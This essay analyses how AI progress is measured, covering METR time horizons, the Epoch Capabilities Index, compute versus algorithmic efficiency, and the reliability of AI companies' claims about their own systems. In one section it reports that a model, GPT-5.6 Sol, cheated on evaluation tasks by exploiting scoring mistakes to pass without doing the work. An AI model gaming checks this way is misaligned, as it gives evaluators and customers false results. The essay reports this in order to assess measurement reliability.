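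This example only illustrates the arithmetic, because later models have already passed its starting point. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The target is also lenient, since a model reaches it by succeeding at half of the month-long tasks. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours. Reaching a working month from there would take 5.4 doublings, compared with 3.4 from 16 hours. Forecasters who publish dates must also decide whether the doubling time will change.

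### Few long tasks, and a model that cheated

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. By early 2026, it was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Its original collection had 170 tasks, of which 14 took people eight hours or more. Time Horizon 1.1, the collection it introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, including 31 of that length. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to say how long a task would have to be before the model usually failed. Lee reports that David Rein, a METR researcher, warned readers to take the word "noisy" seriously.

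By this formula, a few tasks can greatly change the time horizon. On a curve as shallow as Opus 4.5's, raising the success rate at a given task length from 50% to 60% doubles the time horizon. With 31 long tasks, that increase is about three tasks. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

The statistical modelling matters too, though less. In March 2026, METR corrected its modelling, which lowered its estimated horizons for recent models by up to 20%. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours in February to about 12 hours. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% cut amounts to about a month of progress.

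The problem was much bigger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026. In some attempts the model cheated, meaning that it got a passing score without doing the work. A model can do this by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program, for example. METR obtained a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored those attempts. The lowest and highest values are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is over a year of progress at the fastest of METR's three rates.

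Neither extreme is obviously right. A customer gets nothing from a faked result, which is a good reason to count cheating as failure. But a model that found a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly if there had been none, so counting all these attempts as failures may underestimate its ability. METR did not regard its June figures as robust. Someone who accepted the 270-hour figure would have concluded that AI had already passed the working month in the example above.

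### How much do the human times matter?

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the series provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He objects that METR timed a very small and biased group of people, mostly from its own circle. He also objects to the tasks. METR acknowledges that all of them can be scored automatically, that none involves working with or against other agents, and that very few penalize mistakes.

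A reanalysis of METR's data partly answers the first objection. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, notes that METR treats the average human time for each task as exact. In reality, some tasks had only a few human attempts, and METR leaves out the attempts that failed. The reanalysis changed these assumptions one at a time:

- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28–47%.
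- Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.
- A consistent error as large as the typical difference between one person and another changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. This is because if METR's testers all took twice as long as typical professionals, every task would look twice as long and every model's horizon would double. On a logarithmic chart, that would move the whole line up without changing its slope. The author writes under a pseudonym and had AI write nearly all the code, but published the code so that others can check the result.

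METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the slope by making long tasks look shorter than they are and lowering the measured horizons of recent models. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about 7.5 times in 35 months, or once every 4.7 months. If the human times behind Opus 4.6's horizon were half as long as they should be and those behind GPT-4's were correct, the horizon would have doubled 8.5 times, or once every 4.1 months. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

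None of this answers Witkin's objection to the tasks, which bears on whether the trend applies to ordinary work. The success rates OpenAI reported for real research tasks allow a rough check. A curve fitted to the October 2026 rates gave a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, and the same type of curve gives just under an hour for March. That is a doubling time of about five months, not far from METR's recent trend. However, each horizon comes from only two success rates, and the mix of tasks may have changed.

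### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI takes a different approach, with no human times at all. It estimates how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is from the same table of scores. Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows this formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b describes how sharply the benchmark's scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

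The formula lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has a difficulty of 2, and both have α = 2. A model with a capability of 1 would score 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. If a newer model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, its capability must be 2, and we would expect it to score 98% on the easy one. Researchers don't know the difficulties in advance and estimate them from models that have taken both tests, so the method needs many such models.

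Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model tested on fewer than four. They started every capability and difficulty at zero, then adjusted all the values together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The formula has no natural zero or unit, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does stretching the scale and shrinking every α to match. They therefore fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its α at 1. The published ECI uses the same approach with larger numbers.

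On the original scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 of 2.09 and GPT-5 of 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The increase was nearly linear, even though the method uses no information about release dates or computing power.

A unit of capability means little by itself, so Ho and colleagues converted it into METR's time horizons. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that METR had tested and checked it on the rest:

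time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, the formula gives about three hours, which matches METR's estimate. Across the models, capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while a typical single benchmark explained 62%. At 0.55 units a year, the formula implies that the time horizon doubles about every four months, although the paper's main text rounds this to five. The agreement with METR's recent trend offers some reassurance, but it isn't independent confirmation because the conversion uses METR's measurements.

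More recent figures use the published index. Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Under Naam's rule of five points per doubling of the 80% horizon, those rates imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months. The two series start at different times and are calculated differently, so the gap between them is weak evidence that progress is speeding up. METR estimated that Anthropic's own version, the AECI, was rising 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

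A single number also doesn't show what each model is good at. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. If companies concentrate on coding and Epoch AI adds more coding benchmarks, the index will rise faster even if the models' other abilities don't change.

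The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is hard to estimate when nearly every model scores close to zero, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates it. Some scores also come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models.

### When METR changed its tasks

Any long series of measurements eventually needs harder tasks, and adding them can change the calculated rate of progress even if the models stay the same. When METR switched to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. In the working-month example, the switch brings the projected date forward by about two and a half months.

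Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the two versions using seven models that METR had measured on both. He fitted this line:

log₂(new horizon) = α + β log₂(old horizon)

If β were 1, every horizon would be multiplied by the same number, and the doubling time would stay the same. Costa found a β of 1.206, so a model whose horizon was twice as long as another's on the old scale had one about 2.3 times as long on the new scale. Dividing the old doubling time of 109 days by 1.206 gives about 90 days, almost exactly METR's new figure. The stretched scale can therefore account for nearly all of the apparent speed-up.

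The estimate of β is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 models measured on both versions. His method also wrongly treats the old horizons as exact. The possible stretch still matters because, as of February 2026, METR had no Time Horizon 1.1 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so a series that starts in 2019 has to join the two scales. If the new scale is stretched, part of any acceleration at the join comes from the change of tasks.

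METR extended its evaluations again on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers publicly available models and abilities that could speed up AI research. It adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the original collection, along with more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), says that some abilities continued to improve exponentially but that the models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

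In one judgement task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Companies can train models by trial and error on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Such training is much harder for a task like choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether a choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

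A finding that none of the evaluations was useful is a poor basis for measuring a rate. It shows that the models fell below the METR staff's standard, but a model that improved from terrible to nearly useful would still score zero. To calculate a trend, METR would need tasks that some models can partly do, or a scale that gives partial credit.

Very long tasks also take a lot of work to time. Having five skilled people each spend a working month on one task would take 835 hours, and some of them would probably fail. Testers have to rely more on estimates for such tasks, so the human times are less certain for the tasks needed to measure the strongest models. METR notes in the full title of its update that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

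### One organisation, and seven systems

Costa originally wanted to forecast AI milestones by relating models' abilities to their training compute. He collected public information on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, but it rarely covered both abilities and training compute for the same system, so he concluded that he could not make the forecasts this way without strong extra assumptions. Open-weight models have parameters that anyone can download, while developers of closed models keep the parameters private.

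| Type of system | Number | With a compute estimate | With a METR time horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 62 | 43 | 26 | 7 |

The gaps follow a pattern. None of the closed systems released in 2026 had a compute estimate, so the gaps include the newest models in the sample, which matter most for a forecast. Filling them in by assuming that these models resemble older ones would be guessing the answer.

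Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his collection (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Those results share tasks, testers and statistical methods, so a mistake in any of these could affect all 52. They are much weaker evidence than 52 measurements by separate groups would be.

Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and its 62 systems are a selection, not a full list. Costa chose many of them because they were useful for comparing compute with ability, which partly explains METR's large share. He also had no access to companies' private records, which may be far more complete. The 73% figure therefore describes his selection and can't be applied to AI testing as a whole.

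METR's role is still unusually large for an organisation of its size. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR as a nonprofit of about 30 people whose chart is popular with Wall Street investors as well as AI researchers. Private philanthropies provide most of its money. The major AI companies do not pay it, but they give it free computing credits in exchange for help testing their models. A second organisation with its own tasks and human testers could show how much of the trend depends on METR's choices.

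Even a perfectly measured trend would not establish what caused it. Costa drew a line through the seven systems that had both a compute estimate and a time horizon, but he warned against treating it as a law. Newer models usually combine more training compute, better training methods and more inference compute, and seven systems are too few to separate these effects.

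## How much of the progress was bought with more computing power?

A company can improve its AI systems by using more computing power or by finding better ways to use what it has. Timelines for future progress depend on how much each contributes, because no company can increase its spending several-fold every year for long. If bigger budgets produced most of the recent progress, progress will slow when budgets stop growing so fast, unless methods improve quickly enough to compensate.

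### Dividing the growth

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, due to better algorithms or data. If a developer needs a sixth as much compute as last year for the same result, and uses five times as much as it did last year, it gets what last year's methods would have produced with 30 times last year's compute.

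Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to give each factor a share of the growth:

share due to compute = log(compute growth) / [log(compute growth) + log(efficiency growth)]

Log 5 is about 0.70 and log 6 is about 0.78, so compute's share is 0.70/1.48, or 47%. The table below keeps compute growth at 5 times a year and changes only efficiency growth.

| Efficiency growth per year | Combined growth per year | Share due to compute | Doubling time after a slowdown in compute |
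|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 times | 59% | 7.2 months |
| 6 times | 30 times | 47% | 6.2 months |
| 16 times | 80 times | 37% | 5.5 months |

The last column assumes that time horizons now double every four months and that compute growth then falls to 1.5 times a year, roughly what a fixed budget allows as chips get cheaper. It also assumes that horizons keep rising in step with compute and efficiency combined. Efficiency might improve more slowly too, since researchers need compute to test new methods.

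### Why the efficiency estimates differ

Epoch AI thinks almost all the evidence points to very fast software progress, with the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falling several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. It also considers the existing estimates extremely uncertain because they rely on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions. Outsiders mostly have to compare published models that differ in size, data and method all at once.

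Some methods also help more in larger training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. If researchers measured it in the larger run, the whole fourfold gain would count as efficiency under the formula above, although a company without the extra compute could not have had most of it. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, too short a time for scale to change much, so he expects the distortion in their figures to be small. It could be larger in estimates that compare models many years apart.

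Prices give another estimate. Luke Emberson and David Roodman, writing for Epoch AI, found that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. The price falls by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when a level of performance is new and by 32% a quarter (5-fold a year) two years later, so the result depends heavily on whether an analyst follows new abilities or old ones. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or competitors appear, so the 13-fold figure measures more than efficiency.

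*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) gives a broader breakdown that covers both training and running models in the United States. It estimates that in each of 2024 and 2025, spending on compute grew by over 140%, raw computing capacity by over 200%, and AI output adjusted for quality by over 2,000%. At those minimums, capacity tripled and output rose 21-fold each year, so capacity accounts for about 36% of the growth in output on a logarithmic scale. This is close to the bottom row of the table, but it measures something different. A 21-fold rise in output means the country could produce 21 times as much AI work of a given quality, which need not make the best model any more capable.

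### One chart, two readings

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace of improvement in computer chips, would have produced only a sevenfold increase. OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. It thought the trend could last several more years and that people should prepare for systems far more capable than those of the day.

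Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, used the trend to argue that AGI might be near. Ben Garfinkel, in a guest post for AI Impacts, thought that the same data could just as easily be evidence against this. Suppose AI made 18 units of progress in those years. Someone who believed that compute had doubled three times would have credited each doubling with 6 units, but on learning that it had doubled 18 times, they would credit each with only 1. They should also expect the growth in compute to end sooner, because it was costing more than they had realised. Garfinkel noted that people in other fields usually see fast-rising research inputs as bad news. Drug companies, for example, worry that they spend more and more to discover new medicines at the same rate.

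In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated how long companies and governments could afford the growth in computing power. The largest training runs were growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at roughly $10 million. If the trend continued, the largest run would cost $20 billion in about 3.5 to 4.5 years, about as much as Amazon or Google spent on all its research and development in a year. The US government could sustain the trend until a run cost $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, which would happen in 5 to 6 years. Much cheaper specialised chips might extend the trend by another 3 to 4 years.

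But Carey also found that the trend might pass an important threshold before it became unaffordable. A mid-range estimate of the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years was about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest training run would exceed that within four years. An AI with that much compute could learn to do what an 18-year-old can, provided that its learning algorithm and data were as good as a person's. Garfinkel accepted that if such a threshold existed, faster growth in compute would mean reaching it sooner, perhaps in five years instead of ten. But he doubted that anyone could show convincingly that reaching it would be almost enough for AGI.

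Carey was right that the pace could not last. Over the whole period from 2012 to 2022, compute in the largest runs doubled every 5.7 months, or grew about 4.3-fold a year, compared with more than 11-fold at OpenAI's rate. Garfinkel considered a slowdown in AI likely, but it did not follow, since GPT-3 and GPT-4 came in the next few years. Compute was still growing fast, and developers were also finding better methods.

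Hindustan Times cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5 times a year since 2020. If a training run costs $1 billion now and that trend continues, a run will cost $150 billion in four years and over $500 billion in five. Growth in training compute will still have to slow before then unless AI products earn enough to pay for runs of that size.

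### When a record costs more to set

A company pays for training once, but it pays for inference compute every time someone uses the model. More inference compute can raise the score of an unchanged model, as extra processors did for AlphaGo. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts and a computer can check each answer. With 16 independent attempts, the model has a 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, chance of solving the problem at least once, but it uses 16 times as much inference compute. On a chart that shows only scores and dates, this increase would look like a large advance.

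It is easy to overlook how much computing power went into an impressive result. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who was amazed that an AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. The total compute depends on how many copies of the model were working and how much compute each one used, so it can't be calculated from the running time alone.

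An expensive result shows that AI can do a task, but an employer also needs to know whether AI can do it for less than a person's wages. At the average rate that Emberson and Roodman found, a result that costs $1,000 today would cost about $80 in a year and $6 in two. A result that is too expensive to be useful today may therefore soon be cheap enough. But the price estimates come from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and developers may have trained their models for such tests, so ordinary work might not get cheaper as quickly.

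A developer can't rely on more inference compute forever, either. If the compute it uses per task grows tenfold each year and the price of compute falls 1.5-fold a year, a task that costs $1 now will cost about $300 in three years. For many jobs, the cost would soon be more than a person charges. The developer would then have to find more efficient methods or accept slower progress.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview a break in the trend?

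In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's chart of its in-house index, the AECI, shows the model roughly 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two months earlier. At the previous rate of about 16 points a year, that gain would have taken about six months.

Anthropic's estimate of how much the rate increased depended on where it divided the data. With a break at Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With a break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The second figure depends heavily on one model and its announcement date. If Anthropic had waited another month to announce it, the same 8-point gain would have taken three months instead of two, and the rate between the two models would have been a third lower. Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the public index and found a smaller jump, although at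 least one of his converted scores did not match the published one.

An unusually large training run could have produced the jump, but Anthropic has not published Mythos Preview's training compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed about 10²⁷ FLOP based on the company's total supply of compute. That is roughly on the long-run trend for the largest training runs in 2026, so the run may have been ordinary by the industry's standards. It could still have been large for Anthropic, since leaked information described the model as the first of a new class, larger than Opus.

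Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of where two months of normal progress would have put it. If compute normally grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 6-fold, four months of progress is roughly equivalent to a 3.1-fold increase in compute. A run about three times as large as Anthropic's usual growth would have produced could therefore account for the whole jump. Greenblatt's guess could easily be wrong by that much, so the public evidence can't show how much of the jump came from extra compute.

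Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. That is what we would expect if the jump came from a larger class of model, though Anthropic may also have finished most of the work on Opus 4.7 too early to use any new methods. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and credited the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from AI, but it gave further details only to outside reviewers. Better research and a larger training run may both have contributed. Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster rate would continue.

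If Greenblatt's guess is right, Mythos Preview also passed Carey's threshold for simulating a brain for 18 years, about four years later than the 2018 trend implied. Passing the threshold did not bring AGI, because one of Carey's conditions was not met. Language models still learn from far more text than any 18-year-old has read.

### Has spending bought the recent acceleration?

In a November 2026 analysis of the wider speed-up, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found, according to Smith, that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress cost more in research spending than the one before. They also estimated an economic model of AI systems improving themselves and concluded that new ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find.

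Progress can speed up even as it gets more expensive. Suppose research spending triples every year while the cost of a unit of progress doubles. The industry then makes 1.5 times as much progress each year as it did the year before. If spending only doubled, the rate of progress would stay constant, and if spending grew more slowly, progress would slow down. An acceleration driven by rising spending therefore gives little reason to expect another one after budgets level off.

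*Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 post by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports a similar objection from sceptics, that Anthropic's gains seemed to come from compute spending that was growing even faster. METR, as quoted by Smith, ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Both could be right, because compute spending also pays for experiments and running the AI systems that help researchers.

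Anthropic's safety policy makes the same distinction. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), for acceleration to count as "dramatic" under the policy, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating that research rather than from compute or other inputs.

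Doubling the rate of progress without faster growth in compute would require efficiency to grow far faster. In the middle row of the table, compute and efficiency together grow 30-fold a year, so twice that rate on a logarithmic scale is 30², or 900-fold. If compute still grew 5-fold, efficiency would have to grow 180-fold a year instead of 6-fold. But a capabilities index could rise twice as fast with a much smaller change in efficiency growth if the company also used more inference compute or concentrated its training on the kinds of task the index covers.

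## How reliable are companies' statements about their own systems?

Most details about AI and its risks have come from the companies themselves, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes. A company's statement is strong evidence only when the company would have been much less likely to make it if it were false, which depends partly on what it stands to gain by saying it.

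### Reasons to overstate and to understate

A company that seems to be ahead can raise money on better terms, charge customers more and attract researchers who want to work on the strongest systems. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Scripps News thought the sale could be the largest of its kind ever.

The same company can lose by seeming too advanced. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. By then, the company plans to have taken specific steps to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor AI development inside the company. Such steps cost money and can slow the work, so a company near the threshold has a reason to report that it hasn't crossed it. A law that imposed duties on companies once their AI reached a certain level of ability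 would create the same incentive.

Companies also hide their methods from rivals. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the public version of an 11-week outside assessment by METR. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That may well be true, but readers can't tell whether a given redaction was necessary or just suited the company.

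Because these incentives conflict, companies are more likely to overstate a system's abilities in a product launch and to understate them in a safety report. Discounting all their claims by the same amount would therefore be a mistake.

### The Gemini video and the special Llama 4

In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini models with a video. In it, a person drew pictures, moved cups and made hand gestures while the model seemed to watch and answer aloud. But Google had given the model still images from the footage and typed prompts. A note under the video disclosed only that Google had cut the delays and shortened the answers.

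The editing changed what the model appeared able to do. In the video, it recognised a game of rock, paper, scissors from a few silent gestures. According to Google's own account of the prompts, someone gave it pictures of all three gestures together, asked what the person was doing and added the hint that it was a game. About a year later, OpenAI and Google both released systems that could discuss live video, so viewers who took the video literally would have dated that ability roughly a year too early.

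When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The score was enough for second place, but it came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked about 32nd when LMArena added it. Meta's announcement had mentioned the experimental version, but LMArena said the company should have made it clearer that this was a customised model.

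Shivalika Singh and colleagues later reported that Meta had privately tried 27 versions on the leaderboard before the launch. Testing many versions and publishing the best result inflates the score even if nobody tunes anything. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average.

### The "AGI era"

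Greg Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, made the remark about an "AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI claimed specific test results for the model but did not claim that it had passed a test for AGI.

Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* interprets OpenAI as saying that AGI might have arrived or become imminent. No test result could refute such a vague claim. Musser adds that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago but still falls short of others. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed the term before companies adopted it, told Musser that Astra did nothing Goertzel couldn't do himself, though it worked faster.

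OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the company's task data from that month, its agents still often needed people to step in, which fits this definition badly. Most of those tasks came before Astra's release, so the data can't establish what Astra can do. A forecaster can learn more from OpenAI's description of its research "intern" than from Brockman's phrase, because the description commits OpenAI to something that others could check.

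### What counts as AI-written code?

Google has published figures for AI's share of its code that measure different things. In June 2024 its engineers put the share at 50%, using this formula:

share = accepted AI characters / (accepted AI characters + characters typed by hand)

The formula leaves out pasted text and counts every character that an autocomplete tool fills in, even when the programmer had already decided what to write. That October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Charting this figure with the one from four months earlier would make it look as if AI's share had halved.

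By April 2025, Pichai's figure for the share of Google's new code written with AI help was well over 30%. In June he said that the more important measure was how much faster Google's engineers worked because of AI, and he estimated the gain at 10%. That is also the company's own estimate, but it is easier to believe because it is modest.

Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, or added to shared projects, in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its August risk report said Claude wrote a "large majority" of its production code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

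The share of code written by AI can't show how much more work gets done. If people write as much code as before and AI adds four times that amount, AI's share is 80% and total output is five times as large. AI's share is also 80% if people write a fifth as much as before and AI makes up the difference, but then total output hasn't changed.

### From code to research

Anthropic also published a figure for total output. In the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged, on average, eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what this might mean for the speed of research. He started from a standard economic formula for something that needs two inputs:

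research output = code^a × other work^(1−a)

Here a is the share of time researchers spent on code before AI, and other work includes thinking, planning experiments and writing. Kwa set a at one half. If other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by 8^0.5, or 2.83. Extra code adds less and less output when ideas and experiments don't increase with it.

The formula assumes that code can partly replace other work. Kwa varied how easily it could do so, and the answer stayed close to 2.83. In the most extreme version, code is useless without a matching amount of other work. Researchers who had spent half their time on other work could then at most double that work, by giving it all their time. They would have no use for more than double the code, which is hard to reconcile with an eightfold rise.

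Faster researchers still have to wait for computers. Ryan Greenblatt suggested that the pace of research might be roughly researcher speed^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this formula, if compute is held constant, making researchers 2.83 times as fast would make research only 1.77 times as fast.

All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but AI often writes more lines for the same job, and people ask it for code they would never have bothered to write by hand. The table applies Kwa's and Greenblatt's formulas to three assumptions.

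| Assumption about the new code | Increase in useful code | Researcher speed | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| AI needs 1.5 times as many lines, and half the code is useless | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Kwa took the figure of 1.83 from a METR experiment, where the uncertainty ran from 1.22 to 2.57. He thought that coding agents probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as fast, with 2.5 times as a reasonable central estimate, but some of his colleagues disagreed. His model's estimate could be too low because it counts only AI's help with code. It could be too high because the model assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that best advances the research, while some may write more code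 simply because AI has made it more fun.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps them. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that its heaviest users estimated a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x, according to a post by Hjalmar Wijk quoted in *wunan's shortform*. The gap suggests that a few people gave very high answers. Wijk suspected that the estimates were inflated.

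METR had tested this kind of self-assessment in the experiment that Kwa drew on. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

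The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

The slowdown may not apply to other programmers. These developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and the models are now old. Their misjudgement of their own speed is more relevant to company surveys. A job that would have taken them 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it but felt like 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's users made the same error, their median reported gain of 2 times would really be about 1.3 times. Nobody knows whether they did, since they had used AI much more than these developers had.

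METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) includes data from a larger experiment, started in August 2025, on how much AI speeds up developers. In it, 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before were 18% quicker with AI (with an interval from 38% quicker to 9% slower), and the newcomers were 4% quicker (15% quicker to 9% slower).

Neither result rules out that AI made no difference, but the experiment probably missed some of the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the experiment lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR thought developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considered the new figures too unreliable to show how much, and decided to redesign the experiment.

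### The research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that grades AI's role in the company's research and development from AL0, where AI has no role, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude reached AL4 on 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It had not reached AL5 in any area.

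Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI work. If the models overrate Claude by about the same amount each time, the 26% is too high but the increase is real.

Sorting tasks into levels can also make the change look larger than it was. More than 90% of the work already involved AI at least as a collaborator, so a modest improvement could have moved many tasks from just below the AL4 threshold to just above it.

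The share of research work that Claude leads differs from the amount by which it speeds up research. Suppose the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now take none. If everything else takes as long as before, research takes 74% of the old time, so it goes 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The gain is smaller if people spend time checking Claude's results, and larger if AI also speeds up the remaining work.

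*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated the index and calculated that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. The date depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The share reaches 100% in early 2028 if it keeps rising by about 25 percentage points every six months, but by about November 2026 if it keeps multiplying at the rate it did from February to August.

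### What Anthropic said about its own threshold

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough to use. In the February 2026 report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had done so well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work that those tests could no longer rule out such automation.

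METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found several faults in the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic would not have known that any of them were worried.

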